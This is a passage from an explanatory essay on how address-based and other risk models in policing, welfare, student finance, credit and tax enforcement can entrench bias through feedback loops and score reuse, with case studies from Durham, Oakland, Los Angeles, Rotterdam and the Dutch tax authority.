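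The vote could be very close. Urwin describes a 34-year-old man, arrested for drink-driving in 2013, for whom 198 trees voted low, 196 moderate and 115 high. If two trees had switched from low to moderate, he would have moved to the moderate band.

Five months later the police arrested the same man for arson and wounding. The study therefore counted his low-risk forecast as one of the tool's most dangerous errors, although a court later found him not guilty. Another man received a caution for criminal damage, but the study counted him as not having reoffended because he had gone to the police station voluntarily and had not been arrested. HART was in effect predicting arrests in County Durham rather than crimes. It also had no access to records from other forces.

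### How accurate it was

Urwin tested the finished model on 14,882 custody events from 2013 that were not used to build it. This table converts the results into rates per 1,000 events.

| Forecast | Serious offence followed | Only less serious offences | No offence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 63 | 100 | 22 | 185 |
| Moderate | 49 | 325 | 136 | 510 |
| Low | 7 | 58 | 240 | 305 |

The forecast was right 62.8% of the time, down from 68.5% on the data used to build the model. That was still better than rating everyone moderate, which would have been right 48% of the time. But only a third of the people rated high went on to be arrested for a serious offence, partly because the developers deliberately built the model to err towards caution. The force considered it much worse to rate a dangerous person low than to rate a harmless person high. About 2% of the people rated low were later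 arrested for a serious offence, compared with 12% of everyone in the sample.

Urwin's study tested the model on data that were new to it, but the test was not independent. Urwin worked for the force, and her supervisor, Geoffrey Barnes, built HART at Cambridge.

Barnes later compared the tool with custody officers, who had made their own forecasts for people arrested between September 2016 and October 2017. The tool was only slightly more accurate, right 53.8% of the time against the officers' 52.2%, according to Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*. A random guess among three bands would be right only a third of the time, so the campaign group Fair Trials isn't quite fair in *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police* when it compares the tool's figure to flipping a coin.

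### What the two address inputs did

Urwin found a statistically significant link between a suspect's postcode district and the forecast, but with almost 15,000 cases, even a weak link would be significant. Her result works out at about 0.23 on Cramér's V, a common measure of association that runs from 0 to 1.

Even this figure doesn't measure the effect of the postcode. If more people with long criminal records live in one district, more of its residents will get a high forecast whether or not the model uses postcodes. The comparison also included people from outside the county, about whom HART often had no history because it used only Durham's records. Isolating the address's effect would have required changing a suspect's postcode and Mosaic type while keeping the other 32 inputs the same, or rebuilding the model without those two, and the validation study did neither.

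Statt reports in *UK police will start using AI* that, according to the developers, living in a particular postcode had "no direct impact" on the forecast because the model combined it with all the other inputs. A random forest combines every input this way, including past violence. A postcode can't decide the forecast alone, but it can change the result when the trees' votes are close.

There were also arguments for keeping the postcode. Urwin told MPs that removing any input would make the forecasts less accurate, and that the victims of later crimes deserved consideration too. According to a review of the tool, a person's home might also be relevant to a programme meant to help with problems in their life. That supports using an address to decide what help to offer, but not who is too dangerous to receive any.

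### The warning and the campaign

Urwin and Barnes, who knew HART well, reviewed it with Oswald and Grace in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment Policing Models* (2017). In a passage reproduced in Big Brother Watch's *A Closer Look at Experian Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), they warned that the postcode could create a feedback loop. If the police concentrated on the postcodes with the highest forecasts, they would arrest more people there, and those arrests would become data for the next version of the model. They did not report that this had happened. HART advised on people already under arrest, so the loop would also require the force to use its forecasts to direct patrols.

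The review said the force aimed to remove one of the two address inputs. This turned out to be the postcode district, which left Mosaic as the remaining address input. In April 2018 the privacy group Big Brother Watch revealed what Mosaic was in *Police use Experian Marketing Data for AI Custody Decisions*. Durham had paid Experian £25,913 for it. Mosaic's 66 types had names such as "Disconnected Youth" and "Asian Heritage". Experian described "Asian Heritage" as extended families in cheap terraced houses, with those in work mostly in low-paid jobs.

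The types' insulting names could not have changed a forecast, because HART's decision trees used only a code for each type. The way Experian assigned people to the types was a more serious problem, because its sources included personal names linked to ethnicity, along with benefit data and school results. HART did not use race directly, but Mosaic, like Acorn, partly reflected race.

Urwin replied that the force had bought Mosaic to understand its communities better, and that custody sergeants made the final decisions. The force dropped Mosaic less than three weeks after the exposé, as Big Brother Watch (2019) learned through a long freedom of information dispute. Experian also renamed some of the types, changing "Asian Heritage" to "Large Family Living" and "Disconnected Youth" to "Youthful Endeavours". Big Brother Watch considered the changes cosmetic.

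Both sets of accuracy figures come from forecasts for people arrested before these changes, so they can't show whether the tool became less accurate without the address inputs.

Durham stopped using HART in September 2020, according to Thompson, though Fair Trials gives the year as 2021. The force cited the resources needed to keep the model up to date and meet legal and ethical standards. By then the tool had made more than 22,000 assessments of about 12,200 people, and 3,292 of those assessments produced a high rating. The force did not release figures on how many of these people it later prosecuted, so outsiders cannot tell how often a rating, let alone an address, changed what happened to someone.

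### Software that ranks places

Far more British police forces use software that ranks places than software that scores people. Place-ranking software divides a map into small areas and estimates how likely crime is in each one over a coming period, such as the next shift. The addresses it uses are usually those of crime scenes, not suspects' homes.

Some systems treat crime as contagious. Kate Bowers, a crime scientist at University College London, told the same parliamentary committee that after a burglary, the risk to homes within about 400 metres is considerably higher for a short time, such as two weeks. Burglars tend to return to areas they know. A simple version of such a model is:

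risk today = usual daily rate + sum of the boosts from recent crimes nearby

A recent burglary raises the expected rate nearby, and this boost shrinks with distance and time. Suppose square A usually has 0.010 burglaries a day and square B has 0.004. A burglary beside B two days ago adds 0.009, which brings B to 0.013 and ranks it above A. Once the boost fades, A ranks higher again. Other systems also use features of the surroundings or the population, so a neighbourhood can rank higher because of who lives there.

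The simplest response is to send a patrol to the highest-ranked squares. Police may also use predictions to plan targeted operations, surveillance, and stop and search, according to The Justice Gap's *Predictive policing condemned by rights group for encouraging ‘racist and discriminatory’ policing*. Bowers prefers what she calls cocooning, in which officers help to protect the burgled house and its neighbours. These responses affect residents very differently. One household might get better locks while officers stop a teenager from another on the way home, although the software has assessed neither household.

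Bowers also noted that a forecast may cover more ground than officers can reach in a shift, or squares so far apart that no patrol could visit them all. Officers in one of her studies were good at naming places with long-term problems but only about 20% accurate at spotting short-term flare-ups. Her team had not yet compared the officers with predictive software, so the result does not show that the software did better.

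The choice of crime data also matters. Bowers accepted that a system trained on arrests could send officers back to places where they had already made many arrests. Her own models use recorded crime, which she regards as closer to a measure of public demand because victims usually report offences themselves. That argument is good for burglary but weaker for drug possession, which usually enters the records because an officer searched someone.

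### Amnesty's criticism and current practice

Amnesty International UK's February 2025 report, *Automated Racism*, found that at least 33 police forces, almost three-quarters of those in the UK, had used some form of crime prediction. Of these, 32 had used it to predict where crime would happen. Amnesty argues that the data behind the predictions reflect years of discriminatory policing, so the predictions direct still more police attention at Black and poor communities. Its chief executive, Sacha Deshmukh, also said the tools don't reduce crime.

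The total of 32 covers a wide range of methods. In Wales, for example, Amnesty International UK counts hotspot mapping, which all the Welsh forces confirmed using. A hotspot map can be little more than a plot of past offences, with no machine learning. Amnesty also reports that Black people in Gwent are six times as likely as white people to be searched. This is a serious disparity, but the figure doesn't measure how many searches happened because a map sent officers to a particular street. To find out, a force would have to record which patrols followed a prediction and compare their searches with those of other patrols.

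According to National Technology News' *UK police accused of using ‘racist’ prediction tools*, the National Police Chiefs' Council defended hotspot policing and replied that forces use a "wide range of data" to tackle and prevent crime. Bowers told MPs that systematic evidence supports using visible patrols to prevent crime. But patrols could reduce crime in a hotspot even if prediction software were no better than an ordinary map at finding it. Neither less crime nor more accurate software would resolve Amnesty's complaint about who gets stopped.

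The government has continued to fund this kind of policing. In 2021 the Home Office began paying for extra hotspot patrols in 18 forces with high levels of serious violence. It later added two more forces and extended the funding to March 2024. In January 2026 it announced £115 million for PoliceAI, a programme to spread AI across all 43 forces in England and Wales, according to Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance London Townhall*. That total also covers administrative software and other tools, so it doesn't show how much forces will spend on predicting crime by place.

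### Rotterdam's welfare model

Welfare offices face a similar choice about where to direct their checks. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The consultancy Accenture built the first version. Investigators could question people about their finances and visit their homes. The model was trained on 12,707 past investigations and used 315 inputs, including age, sex, family circumstances, command of Dutch and caseworkers' impressions of the person. Inputs derived from addresses included a person's district and how long they had lived at their current address.

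Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model and published an analysis in March 2023. They found that it gave higher scores to women, parents and people who spoke little Dutch. These findings concern other inputs, so they are not evidence that neighbourhood raised anyone's score. The effect of neighbourhood is also hard to guess because the model had so many inputs and could split the same pattern between related ones, such as language and district.

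Rotterdam's audit office warned in 2021 that some of the model's inputs could produce biased results. It also warned that residents could not easily find out how the city had selected them. Rotterdam suspended the model that year, which stopped further scoring but did not help the people it had already investigated.

### Distance from the parental home

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant, and some claim it while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023, the student-finance agency, DUO, used a profile with only three inputs to choose whom to check: the type of education, the student's age, and the distance between the student's address and the parents'. Vocational students, younger students and those who lived close to their parents got higher risk scores. Staff then selected students by hand for home visits. Those whom DUO judged to have broken the rules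 had to repay the extra grant and usually pay a fine.

Distance from the parents' home is more obviously connected to this kind of fraud than a neighbourhood's crime rate is to an unpaid loan. A student registered two streets from her parents could sleep at their house every night, while one registered 150 kilometres away probably couldn't do that and still attend classes. But many students have good reasons to live near their parents, such as a shortage of rooms or a relative who can put them up.

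In 2023 Dutch journalists contacted lawyers representing accused students and reported that nearly all of these students had a migration background. The non-profit Algorithm Audit later examined the process using national statistics on students' origins. It found that students with a non-European migration background were over-represented among those DUO checked, although origin was not an input. These students were more likely to take vocational courses and to live near their parents. The distance between the students' and parents' addresses therefore contributed to the disparity, but so did the type of education, and selection by hand gave staff another opportunity to treat students differently.

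The Dutch government apologised in March 2024 for indirect discrimination. In November the country's data protection authority concluded that the profile was discriminatory and unlawful. The education minister set aside €61 million to return grants and fines to more than 10,000 students, who did not have to prove that they had lived away from home.

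## How does a decision change the data the next model learns from?

Rotterdam trained its welfare model on past investigations, which showed whether the people investigated had broken the rules. The city had no such information about recipients who had not been investigated. When a model chooses whom to check next, the results can become training data for its successor. This is a *feedback loop*, in which a model's decisions shape the data that later train it or its replacement.

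A decision that uses postcode can change the next model's training data in several ways. It can determine which outcomes the organisation sees, alter the outcomes themselves, or change how people behave because they expect to be turned down.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A lender finds out whether someone repays only if it lends to them, so its repayment data have *selective labels*. Labels are selective when outcomes are known only for people who were accepted, searched or investigated as a result of an earlier decision. The problem is common, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have turned up for trial.

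As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains, a model trained on such data estimates P(default | details, accepted). This is the chance of default among applicants with certain details whom someone had already judged worth accepting. The lender wants P(default | details), the chance among all applicants with those details.

The earlier lender, which earns £100 on each repaid loan and loses £1,000 on each default, breaks even when 9.1% of borrowers default. Lending is therefore profitable in an area where 6% of people would default. But if five of the first 50 borrowers default, the lender sees a rate of 10% and stops lending there. It then gets no more evidence about the area, so it never discovers that it was unlucky. Chance would produce five or more defaults among the first 50 borrowers in about 18% of such areas.

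The opposite mistake, underestimating an area's risk, tends to correct itself. If 12% of people in another area would default but only two of the first 50 do, the lender keeps lending and the losses soon appear in its data. Errors against an area therefore tend to last longer than errors in its favour. *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (2025) models this problem across a whole market. A mainstream bank overestimates how unpredictable a minority group's repayments are, and can't correct the error because it doesn't lend to the group, whose members stay with expensive lenders.

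Retraining a model on more accepted applicants can move it as far from the right model as the range of possible models allows, as Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) proved in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. In their example, every applicant would repay, but 90% are one type and 10% are another. The model has a single weight, which raises the score of the rarer type and lowers the score of the common type. The right weight is zero. A lender that starts with any weight above zero accepts only the rarer type, sees them all repay, and raises the weight to its maximum. Real models are more flexible than this one, so the proof establishes how large the error can get rather than how large it usually is.

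### Predictions that change the outcome

A prediction is *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to forecast. In an example from *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo and colleagues, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Suppose 4% of borrowers in an area would default at the lender's lowest price, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises the price enough to add half a point to the default rate. If the lender predicts 10%, 9% of borrowers default. After retraining on that result, it predicts 9%, and 8.5% default. With repeated retraining, the prediction and the default rate both settle at 8%. The model would then pass an accuracy test, even though the price causes half of the defaults.

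Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Under certain technical conditions, repeated retraining settles on a stable model if

ε × β ÷ γ < 1

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, β how strongly a change in the data affects training, and γ how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best fit. A stable model is the best one for the population it has produced, but another model might have produced a population with fewer defaults.

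*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, suggests that a lender could deal with the price effect by predicting default separately for each interest rate. Customers who change their payment patterns to suit the model are harder to deal with.

Good field evidence shows that higher interest rates increase default, but only modestly. Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards*, analysed an experiment on 144,000 customers of a Mexican bank, whose card was aimed at people with little or no credit history. From 2007 to 2009, the bank randomly assigned them annual interest rates of 15%, 25%, 35% or 45%. About 19% defaulted over 26 months. Cutting the rate from 45% to 15% reduced default by 2.5 percentage points, while officials at Mexico's central bank had predicted 8.6. Losing a job raised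 default by 7.6 points over 18 months, about seven times the effect of the rate cut over the same period.

If a lender adds one point of interest for each point of predicted default, the Mexican result implies that each predicted point adds very roughly 0.08 points of real default, compared with half a point in the invented example. A default rate of 4% would then settle at about 4.4%. The rate cut also had no effect on the newest customers, whose short credit histories would make a lender more likely to rely on an address. But the bank set its rates by lottery rather than by predicted risk, so the experiment tested only how interest rates affect default, not the full feedback loop.

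Some predictions instead lead to actions that prevent the predicted outcome. If police patrol a street because a model forecast burglaries there, and the patrols deter burglars, the forecast will look too high.

### People who expect to be misjudged

In 1993 the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury described *self-fulfilling statistical discrimination*, a loop in which acting on a prejudice makes it true. An employer can't see directly whether an applicant has the right skills, so it relies partly on its beliefs about the applicant's group. People who expect the employer to doubt them whatever they do have less reason to acquire the skills.

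Their argument also holds for two districts whose residents are identical. Suppose a job is worth £5,000 to an applicant. Training for it costs £1,000 for a fifth of residents, £2,000 for three fifths and £4,000 for the rest. On the employer's test, 30% of trained applicants clearly pass, 60% of untrained applicants clearly fail, and everyone else gets an unclear result. The employer hires people with unclear results only if it thinks most of them are trained.

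| | District the employer trusts | District it distrusts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained applicants who get the job | 100% | 30% |
| Untrained applicants who get the job | 40% | 0% |
| Expected gain from training | £3,000 | £1,500 |
| Residents who train | 80% | 20% |
| Trained share of those with unclear results | 88% | 30% |

The outcomes in the last row match the employer's opinion of both districts. More data would not change that opinion, because it is accurate, unlike the beliefs of the lender that stopped lending too soon. The residents would respond if the employer changed its standard, but no single resident can make it do so. Quotas don't always solve the problem either. Coate and Loury found that an employer with a quota to fill might lower its standard for the distrusted group so far that training still isn't worthwhile.

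This result is theoretical and depends on people knowing how others judge them. Someone who doesn't know that her street lowers her credit score can't be discouraged by it. Moving to Opportunity found that children who left poor areas early earned more as adults, but better schools or safer streets could explain that even if employers' expectations had no effect.

### Two districts with the same crime rate

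Police records are another case of selective labels, because officers mostly discover crimes in the places they patrol. Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, but past records show 60 crimes in A and 40 in B. Patrols discover 50 more crimes each year.

| | Patrols follow the records | All patrols go to the top district | Patrols split equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 and 40 (A has 60%) | 60 and 40 (60%) | 60 and 40 (60%) |
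| After one year | 90 and 60 (60%) | 110 and 40 (73%) | 85 and 65 (57%) |
| After two years | 120 and 80 (60%) | 160 and 40 (80%) | 110 and 90 (55%) |

If patrols are split in proportion to the records, district A gets 60% of the patrols and produces 60% of the discoveries, so the original imbalance persists. If every patrol goes to the district with the most records, the imbalance grows. The data move towards the truth only in the last column, where patrols ignore the records.

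*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) adds chance to this picture with an urn of coloured balls, red for district A and black for district B. Each day, the colour of a ball drawn at random decides which district the officer visits. The ball then goes back in, along with another of the same colour if the officer discovers a crime.

When the districts have equal crime, the red share settles at a random value whose likely range depends only on the starting numbers. If the urn starts with 60 red and 40 black balls, the final share will probably be between 50% and 69%. With six red and four black, the likely range is 30% to 86%. In either case, no one can tell from the records that the districts have equal crime.

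Unequal crime rates produce a runaway loop. If the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B should get about 52% of the patrols, but Ensign and colleagues proved that in the long run it gets all of them. This shift can be very slow. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour, B's share on the urn's average path reaches 60% after about 7,000 recorded crimes and 90% after more than a trillion.

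The loop runs faster when the system discards old records, because new ones then count for more. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with estimates of drug crime in two areas of Oakland, California. One area had 57% of the crime, but within 1,000 simulated days the model was sending all patrols there.

Residents' crime reports weaken the loop because they don't depend on where officers go. If these reports and the crimes officers discover count equally, the formula from Ensign and colleagues gives the busier Oakland area about 60% of patrols, close to the correct 57%. That assumes residents report crime at the same rate everywhere. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) says that a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims reported less, whatever the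 actual crime rate.

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the discovered crimes before training the model on the rest. If 90% of patrols go to A, the police drop 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. If both districts had equal crime, 100 discoveries would split 90 to 10, and nine from each would remain. The researchers tested this on the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial system that, like the burglary model described earlier, treats crime as contagious. The corrected forecasts varied around the true crime ratio, while the uncorrected ones swung widely between runs.

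The correction requires a record of where patrols went. It also requires some patrols in every district, because no adjustment can account for crimes that nobody looked for. Ensign and colleagues also acknowledge that the correction might fail if what officers discover doesn't reflect the true crime rate, for example because officers search people more readily in one district than in another.

### The Oakland simulation

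The Oakland estimates come from Kristian Lum and William Isaac, whose *To predict and serve?* (2016) is the best-known study of this kind of loop. They ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's 2010 drug crime records. For comparison, they estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population of the city.

Recorded drug crime varied far more between areas of Oakland than estimated drug use did. Drug arrests were about 200 times as common in West Oakland and around International Boulevard as elsewhere, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016). Ensign and colleagues compare the area with the most records, which had 609 incidents, with one chosen at random, which had seven. Estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first area.

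The algorithm sent patrols back to the places with the most crime records. Lum and Isaac calculated that Black residents would have faced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. When Lum and Isaac added extra discovered crimes in the targeted places, the algorithm favoured those places even more.

The two findings depend on different assumptions. The comparison with drug use relies on where people live, but some drug crime happens elsewhere. Lum's organisation, HRDAG, defends this choice in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, arguing that roughly 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. The loop requires only that extra patrols find extra crime and that the police feed those discoveries back into the system, so it doesn't depend on the estimates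 of drug use.

No officer acted on these predictions, because the study ran the algorithm on past data (The Markup, 2021). Drug records are also especially prone to this kind of feedback loop because they depend heavily on searches.

### The Los Angeles trial

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, looked for bias in a real deployment. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police received a daily map of 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. A lottery decided each day whether the algorithm's boxes or a human analyst's were used, and the officers didn't know which they had. The patrols targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

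The table adds up the results for the three divisions, adjusted for an unequal number of days in one of them.

| | Analyst's map | Algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests in the divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black share of those arrests | 41% | 41% |
| Arrests inside the boxes | 169 | 326 |
| Black share of those arrests | 49% | 56% |
| Reported crimes inside the boxes | 1,699 | 3,672 |
| Arrests per 100 crimes in the boxes | 9.9 | 8.9 |

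Across whole divisions, the algorithm made no difference to the ethnic mix of people arrested. The trial is good evidence here because a lottery chose the map and there were thousands of arrests. Inside the boxes, the Black share of arrests was seven percentage points higher with the algorithm. The researchers' test found no significant difference in ethnic mix, but with so few arrests it could easily have missed one. A rough margin of error runs from a fall of two points to a rise of 17.

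Arrests inside the boxes nearly doubled, which Brantingham and colleagues attribute to the algorithm's success in picking places with more crime. That is plausible, since arrests per crime did not rise. But the choice of map also changed where police recorded arrests. If the police had trained the algorithm on arrests, this change would have driven the feedback loop that Oswald and colleagues warned of in Durham.

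The Los Angeles algorithm used crime reports instead, so the trial did not test the loop from the Oakland simulation. The trial also couldn't detect a slow build-up, because the longest run lasted only 239 days and the maps alternated at random, so any lasting change in the records could have affected both the algorithm's days and the analysts' days. It compared the algorithm only with analysts, who may have had biases of their own, and it did not count stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

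Patrols may even have worked against a feedback loop by preventing crime. At average patrol levels, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts', though the difference could be due to chance. The published version discloses that two of the three researchers co-founded PredPol and were directors of the company, which is a reason to want an independent replication. Replication is difficult because, according to The Markup, companies that sell such software have not released their raw data.

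In 2026, Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found feedback loops in both predictive software and ordinary hotspot policing. The predictive software was fairer and more accurate over that period, but its bias grew faster. In some versions trained on all recorded crime, the loop sent a growing share of officers to white neighbourhoods. A loop amplifies whatever imbalance is in the records, so which neighbourhoods get more officers depends on the city and the data.

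### Loans that change the next credit score

A lending decision also affects the borrower's own record. Of the two applicants who differed only in where they lived, one was refused a loan and the other got one. If the second woman repays it, she will have a stronger record the next time she applies. A later model would then detect a real difference between their repayment histories, even if it didn't use addresses.

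Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled this effect with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850. They assumed that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150:

expected change = 75 × P(repay) − 150 × P(default)

A borrower with an 85% chance of repaying gains 41 points on average, while one with a 60% chance loses 15. Borrowers gain on average only if their chance of repaying is above two thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan would require at least an 80% chance of repayment, so its usual borrowers gain on average.

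The researchers then made the bank approve the same share of Black and white applicants. To maximise its profit under this rule, the bank lent to Black applicants with scores so low that Black applicants' average score fell. When each default cost ten times the profit on a good loan, the bank lent more cautiously and the same rule didn't lower the average. A rule that instead equalised approval rates among people who would repay didn't lower it in either case.

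The 75-point gain and 150-point loss are assumptions, and the model covers only one round of lending. It also assumes that a refusal doesn't lower the applicant's score. The result still matters for anyone who wants lenders to approve more people in poor districts, because borrowers who can't repay one loan find it harder to get the next.

Fairer lending can also benefit the lender. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, compared lending policies before and after borrowers' scores had responded to them. A policy that gave more weight to fairness sometimes cost the lender less in the end, because borrowers who repaid came back with better scores. This can happen if disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point become cheaper to serve after being accepted than after being refused. But the lender's gain doesn't always help borrowers.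 If the lender measures its success by accuracy, it can appear to improve because applicants have become less creditworthy and are therefore easier to refuse correctly.

### Which loops have researchers observed?

None of these studies followed a working system through several rounds of decisions and retraining. The field evidence covers single links.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A lender sees no repayments from people it refuses | Always true |
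| A false belief about an area then persists | Mathematical models |
| A higher interest rate causes more defaults | Observed in Mexico, but not among the newest customers |
| People invest less because they expect distrust | Theory |
| The choice of patrol map changes where arrests happen | Observed in Los Angeles |
| Those records attract more patrols, year after year | Simulations of Oakland and Baltimore |
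| Approvals and refusals change later credit scores | Simulation with real scores and assumed effects |

A police force could test the sixth link by recording where every patrol goes and sending a few to places chosen at random. A lender could test the second link by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and seeing how many repay.

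## How does one decision become evidence of trustworthiness in another?

A lender may refuse a woman partly because of her postcode, and she may next deal with a landlord, a phone company or an employer. *Score reuse* means using the outcome of one decision as an input to another, often by a different organisation. The feedback loops described so far stayed within one lender or police force, which could examine how its own decisions had changed its data. An organisation that buys a score or receives a list usually can't do that, because it gets the result without the reasons.

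Credit files usually show that someone applied for credit, but not whether the lender agreed. Someone refused by one lender may apply to several others, and recent credit enquiries are among the 12 criteria in SCHUFA's new score. A refusal based on an address could therefore lower a person's score, even though the new score no longer uses addresses.

### Where the records go

Credit records probably have the widest range of users. SCHUFA holds data on 67.9 million people in Germany and handles more than 165 million checks a year, according to PPC Land. Many of the companies that use its database also add to it. Until October 2023, one phone company sent SCHUFA its customers' names and addresses and reported when they started or ended a monthly contract. A consumer association sued, but in October 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the dismissal of the case. The court accepted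 that the data helped catch fraudsters who take out several contracts under false identities to get expensive phones. It did not decide whether SCHUFA could use the data to judge whether people pay their bills.

CRIF's customers in Austria include phone companies, property firms and the insurer Allianz, which also seems to supply customer data to CRIF, according to noyb. CRIF can keep a record of an unpaid bill of more than €20 for up to seven years, even if the person has since paid it. In most US states, an employer can check an applicant's credit report with her permission.

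Employers learn of arrests through background checks, even when the police never bring a charge. For *The Edge of Stigma* (2014), Uggen, Vuolo and colleagues sent matched pairs of young men to apply for 300 entry-level jobs. One man in each pair reported an arrest for disorderly conduct that had not led to a conviction. The callback rate for the men who reported an arrest was four percentage points lower. Residents of a heavily patrolled district are more likely to have an arrest like this to report.

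### Counting one postcode three times

When several organisations react to the same fact, their reactions can look like separate pieces of evidence. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds of default by the number of times more common it is among people who default than among people who don't. Suppose 5% of people default, or odds of 1 to 19, and living in a certain postcode doubles those odds to 2 to 19. A lender then refuses everyone from that postcode, and a second company refuses everyone the lender refused. For someone known to live there, both refusals were certain whether or not they would default, so the odds stay at 2 to 19.

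| Evidence counted | Odds of default | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Postcode | 2 to 19 | 9.5% |
| Postcode and one refusal | 4 to 19 | 17.4% |
| Postcode and two refusals | 8 to 19 | 29.6% |

The last two rows are wrong. The lender refused everyone from the postcode, reliable or not, so a refusal gives no further information about any of them, and the right figure is still 9.5%.

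A model trained on both the postcode and the refusals would avoid counting the postcode twice. In its data, people with both the postcode and a refusal would default 9.5% of the time, so its combined weights would double the odds of default only once. The error arises when organisations build their scores separately and someone combines them. For example, a landlord might deduct points for an applicant's address from a credit score that already takes the address into account, and never check the total against what tenants paid.

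Removing the postcode would not solve the problem. A model that uses only past refusals would estimate a 9.5% default rate for people who have been refused. It would then treat residents of that postcode exactly as before, but an auditor who checked its inputs would find no address.

Lenders refuse people for different reasons. Suppose half of those refused were turned down only because of their postcode and default 9.5% of the time, while the other half had missed payments and default 40% of the time. A model given only the fact that someone was refused would estimate everyone's risk at about 25%. That is accurate on average, but it overstates the risk for a woman who has never missed a payment, because other refused applicants have. Moving house would not help her, because the refusal would still be on her record.

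### The Dutch tax authority's blacklist

From November 2013 to February 2020, the Dutch tax authority kept a database of possible and proven fraud called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV). It contained 542,284 entries, some dating back to 2000, and covered at least 244,273 people, according to the data protection regulator's report, *Belastingdienst Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021). Some of these people had committed fraud, but others were listed because of an anonymous tip, a police report or a computer rule that picked out tax returns with unusual deductions. The regulator estimated that about 1,500 of the people listed were victims of fraud.

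When another agency asked for someone's tax details, as a council might while checking a welfare claim, staff could also log the request itself as a warning sign. They did this 45,735 times. The tax authority reasoned that many of the people other agencies asked about also deserved its attention. That may have been true on average, but a council may ask about a claimant simply to confirm that everything is in order.

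When an employee added an entry about someone, the software displayed how often that person was already in the database. According to an internal assessment, the idea was that one tip meant nothing but two could justify an investigation. This reasoning holds only if the tips are independent. If a neighbour reported someone to both the council and the tax authority, and the council then asked the tax authority about that person, a single accusation could produce two entries.

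Staff also recorded fraud that nobody had established. One department uploaded tax returns in bulk with the "fraud" box already ticked. An employee said that about 80% of these returns had needed correction, but accepted that an incorrect return was not necessarily fraudulent. Two departments generally didn't record the results of their investigations, so people they had cleared remained listed as suspects. About 100,000 entries were transferred from older systems without a traceable record of where they had come from.

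If a person was listed in FSV, officials might examine their tax return by hand instead of letting the computer process it. In some cases the authority automatically refused people a payment plan because they were listed. Three models for detecting risky VAT returns used a person's presence in FSV as a warning sign. Some staff could see whether a person was listed but not why. However, *Onderzoek effecten FSV Toeslagen* found that FSV did not itself select people for intensive checks in the benefits department.

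Most people did not know they were listed. Letters asking them for more information did not mention the database. Officials considering a fine after a tip were instructed to remove any documents from the file that could identify the informant. This protected the informant but also made it harder for the accused person to find out where the suspicion had come from.

Entries could include an address, and police reports gave the addresses where officers had found cannabis farms. These addresses identified people or properties. The selection rules the regulator described were based on unusual deductions, such as medical costs or gifts, rather than on neighbourhoods.

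The role of nationality is disputed. DutchNews.nl (2022) reported that the regulator's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said people with Turkish, Moroccan or Eastern European nationality faced extra checks because of it. The government told the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house of parliament, that the consultancy PwC had found references to nationality in the authority's manuals but could not establish whether staff had used it to select tax returns. About 102,000 entries came from automated selection of tax returns, and much of the documentation PwC expected to find on how this worked had never existed.

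### Who received the Dutch data

PwC also searched 18 of the authority's shared mailboxes and found 536 messages in which staff had passed on information connected with FSV to outsiders (*Onderzoek Gegevensdeling met Derden*, 2022). About 90% went to public bodies, such as councils, benefits agencies or the police. The messages covered about 12,000 people, but 11,211 of them were in files attached to four emails. Three went to consultancies that were probably working for the authority, and the fourth went to an employee's private account. The other 532 messages concerned 851 people.

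In 235 cases, an outside organisation formally requested information about someone, and staff added something from FSV that it had not asked for, such as the fact that the person was listed. In one of the emails PwC reproduced, the authority was replying to a council that had asked about a resident under the welfare law. Below the reply was an internal message in which one employee asked another to deal with the request and enter it in FSV. The council could therefore learn that the resident was being added to a fraud database, when the only reason visible in the exchange was the council's own question.

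PwC's total could be too high or too low. Many of the emails had a note in the subject line, such as "booked in FSV", that staff may have added after sending them. PwC also identified about 125 other mailboxes that deserved a search. The government later estimated that data on about 4,000 more people might have gone to outsiders (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2022).

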